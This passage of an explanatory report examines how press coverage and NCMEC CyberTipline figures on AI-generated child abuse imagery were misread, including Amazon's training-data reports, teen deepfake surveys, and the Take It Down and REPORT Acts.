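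Stability AI, the company most associated with the model, replied after publication that another company, RunwayML, had released version 1.5, and Forbes updated the story and its headline. OpenAI told Forbes that it didn't train on any LAION dataset. Midjourney, which Forbes reported had also used LAION-5B, didn't respond.

Levine noted in that story that Stability AI did not appear to have reported any suspected CSAM to the CyberTipline. In April 2024 she reported that it had begun cooperating with NCMEC, as had Anthropic and OpenAI. She didn't claim that the first story led to the change, and OpenAI had started working with NCMEC in 2023.

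The April story also included NCMEC's first figures on AI. The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023, up from about 32 million the year before. NCMEC linked almost 5,000 of them to generative AI, fewer than one in 7,000, but thought the real number was considerably higher. In early 2024 it was getting about 450 such reports a month, only slightly more than the 2023 average of around 400, so "influx" was a strong word for the headline. Fallon McNulty, who ran the CyberTipline, called the volume fairly small and was more worried about what would come next.

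About 70% of the AI-related tips came from mainstream platforms, but McNulty said offenders often made the images elsewhere. Some of the smaller services that appeared often in reports were not cooperating with NCMEC at all. The number of tips depended heavily on which companies were looking for the images, which became a serious problem a year later.

### The 380,000 reports that weren't about AI images

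The total number of CyberTipline reports fell to 20.5 million in 2024. In *Protecting Our Children Online Against the Evolving Offender*, her Senate testimony for NCMEC, Coffren (2025) attributed part of the drop to a new way of bundling reports about viral content. She attributed the rest, about 7 million reports, to less reporting by a handful of platforms and to encryption that stops companies from seeing what users send. Reports related to AI, however, rose by 1,325%, to about 67,000.

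There were 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025. The New York Times published the number that July under a headline about AI-generated abuse images "flooding the internet". Amazon had filed 380,000 of the reports, and for half a year the public had no explanation for this.

Bloomberg found the answer in January 2026, and Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explained what had gone wrong. The form that companies use to report to the CyberTipline has a single checkbox labeled "Generative AI". A company might tick it because a user made an abuse image with AI, typed a request for one or uploaded an existing image to a chatbot. Amazon, however, was ticking it because it was scanning its AI training data and reporting every file whose hash matched a known abuse image.

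Amazon said that none of its 380,000 reports concerned AI-generated material. Those reports made up 78% of the 485,000 "generative AI" reports, so at least that share involved no AI-made image. The share could be higher, because the other companies' reports may also include text requests and old images. Many of Amazon's reports may not have involved abuse material, because the company had deliberately set its scanner to accept loose matches, which it said produced "a high percentage of false positives".

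Pfefferkorn's conclusion that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM goes a little too far, although Amazon's numbers certainly can't show one. Without Amazon's reports, about 105,000 remain for the six months, 75,000 of them from OpenAI. That total is still higher than the 67,000 for all of 2024, and Amazon may have inflated the 2024 figure too, since its AI services filed 30,759 reports of some kind that year. Reports from other companies probably did rise quickly, but it is impossible to tell from a checkbox how many of them concerned AI-made images.

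NCMEC's full-year 2025 figures are more useful because they separate Amazon's reports from the more than 182,000 that involved offenders. Comparing that number with Levine's 5,000 would still exaggerate the growth in offending, since more companies now look for and report this material.

NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was modernizing its reporting system over several years, but that the quality of reports would always depend on the information companies chose to give. Amazon had sent neither the files nor their hashes. In 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, acted on information from NCMEC and opened an inquiry into Amazon's AI services and seven other companies over the quality of their reports. The eight accounted for 81% of all reports in 2025, according to The Record's *Senator launches inquiry into 8 tech giants*.

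### Why the surveys disagree

Police reports miss most of the abuse between classmates, so researchers have surveyed teenagers directly. The March 2025 Forbes story covered one such survey by Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to combat child sexual abuse. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 about fake sexual images of real people. One in eight personally knew someone who had been targeted while under 18, and one in 17 had been targeted themselves.

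The summary of the Forbes story wrongly applies the one-in-eight figure to teenagers under 18. Banerji's *More Teens Than You Think Have Been 'Deepfake' Targets* (2025) correctly reported that the figure for those aged 13 to 17 was one in 10. The mistake is easy to make because respondents could be 18 or older, although the victims had to be under 18. The title of Thorn's own press release, *1 in 8 Teens Know Someone Targeted by Deepfake Nudes* (2025), adds to the confusion. Forbes may have been more careful than the summary suggests.

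The summary also says that deepfake nudes disproportionately affect teenage girls and women. Thorn's results are less clear-cut, with younger teenage boys and young adult women the most likely to say they had been targets, at 10% each. But only 82 respondents in total said they had been targets, so comparisons between groups are uncertain. Most of the 24 respondents who admitted making such images said they had made them of females.

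The share of students who know a victim is also a poor measure of how common victims are. If boys at a school of 1,000 make a fake image of one girl, several hundred students may truthfully say they know a victim.

In 2026, Common Sense Media surveyed 1,314 teenagers aged 13 to 17 about "AI sexual content", a category that included more than deepfake nudes. Fowler reported in *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them* that 44% had seen sexual content they believed was AI-generated. Almost a quarter of those, or roughly one in 10 of all the teenagers, said it showed them or someone they knew. That is close to Thorn's figure for the same ages, though Thorn asked different questions.

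Eight percent had made AI sexual content themselves (11% of boys and 4% of girls). In Thorn's survey, 2% had made a deepfake nude of another person. These figures don't show that the behavior quadrupled in a year, because the 8% could include teenagers who made images of imaginary adults or of themselves, and Thorn's sample included people up to 20. Both figures could also be too low, because the surveys rely on teenagers admitting to something they may know is illegal.

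A third survey, of 557 American teenagers by researchers at George Mason University, is much harder to reconcile with these two. In it, 55.3% said they had created at least one image with "nudification" tools, according to Fight the New Drug, a group that campaigns against pornography. Audacy's *Deepfake nudes have victimized one-third of teens* reported that more than a third said someone had used AI to make sexual images of them without their consent. The 55.3% figure is far above the 8% found earlier for much the same behavior among American teenagers. The researchers may have reached an unusual group or asked a question that covered more behavior. The lower figures are safer to quote until someone explains the gap.

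### The Take It Down Act

When Forbes covered Thorn's survey, Congress was still considering the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. It also requires covered platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had a year to prepare, so the removal rule took effect in May 2026.

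Before the law, the consequences for students who made deepfake nudes varied widely. Forbes' *Teen Boys Deepfaked Her Daughter. Then The School Made It Worse* (2024) described a case at Westfield High School in New Jersey. Dorota Mani, whose daughter was one of the victims, said the harshest punishment any of the boys received was a one-day suspension. Local police declined to bring charges. A school in Beverly Hills expelled five students over a similar incident, and police in Florida arrested two. Punishment can still be fairly light. In March 2026, two boys from Lancaster Country Day School in Pennsylvania received probation for making 350 fake nudes of classmates (Scolforo, 2026, *Two private school boys get probation for using AI*).

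The removal rule lets victims act immediately, without waiting for a court. But it leaves them to find and report the images, as Indicator, a publication on digital deception, pointed out before the rule took effect. By then, classmates may have saved copies. Indicator expected the rule to help on X, which had reliably removed nonconsensual images in an audit that used copyright complaints. But it doubted that fake bikini pictures would qualify for removal.

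Feiner (2026), in *America's dangerous, messy deepfakes crackdown is here*, warned that the law could be "a gift to government censors". A platform with 48 hours to decide has good reason to delete a post before checking whether it is lawful.

It is less clear how the 48-hour rule has been enforced. Fowler's guide for parents, last updated in late July 2026, explains how to use the rule but mentions no penalty against a platform for breaking it. The actions it does describe targeted the tools used to make the images. On July 16, San Francisco's city attorney formally demanded that Apple and Google drop 13 face-swapping apps from their stores. Earlier in the year, plaintiffs sued xAI in federal court over sexual images made with its Grok chatbot, according to The Fulcrum. Targeting the tools could prevent images from being made, which a removal deadline can't do.

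Victims and their families are the people most visibly connected to the law. Ruston (2026), in *Deepfakes, Nudify Apps and Our Kids*, credits Elliston Berry and her mother with helping to pass it. Berry was 14 when a classmate made fake nudes of her. Mani campaigned for the law too. Forbes gave her publicity, but its story can't have started her campaign, because she had already been lobbying for months and testified to a congressional subcommittee the same week the story ran.

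### What became of the CyberTipline bill

The Forbes headline about senators who wanted to "overhaul" the national tipline probably refers to the REPORT Act. Senator Jon Ossoff's *Sens. Ossoff, Blackburn Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Children* describes it as a bill to strengthen the "National Tipline". President Biden signed the act on May 7, 2024, a few weeks after Levine's story on AI-related reports.

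According to Senator Marsha Blackburn's *PASSED* (2023), the Senate approved the bill unanimously on December 14, 2023. That was six days before Levine's story on Stable Diffusion, so her reporting could at most have influenced the final steps. The bill's main provisions don't deal with AI imagery either. Companies already had to report CSAM, and the new law added child sex trafficking, grooming and enticement, according to Blackburn's *SIGNED INTO LAW* (2024). It also raised the fines for failing to report to between $150,000 and $1 million, and required companies to keep evidence for a year.

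Reports of child sex trafficking rose from 5,976 in the first half of 2024 to 62,891 in the first half of 2025, which Coffren attributed to the new duty. She also credited the law with the increase in reports of online enticement. Her explanation is less certain for 2024, because more than half of that year's 546,000 enticement reports arrived in the first six months and the duty didn't begin until November. But in April 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn (2025) asked Google, Microsoft, Discord and X why their reports had fallen sharply since the law passed.

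A broader bill, the STOP CSAM Act, would let victims sue companies that host abuse material and require better CyberTipline reports. It passed out of committee unanimously in June 2025, but in July 2026 Thorn (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. Thorn cited its own survey rather than press coverage of the survey.

One clear example of lawmakers citing a news story about AI-generated CSAM involves the mistaken 2025 figures. According to Pfefferkorn, the press release for a Senate bill on keeping CSAM out of AI training data cited the New York Times article for its claim that AI-generated material had "proliferated at an alarming rate". The bill's purpose was reasonable, since Amazon was finding known abuse images in its training data, but the senators cited those findings as evidence of a different problem, the spread of AI-generated material.
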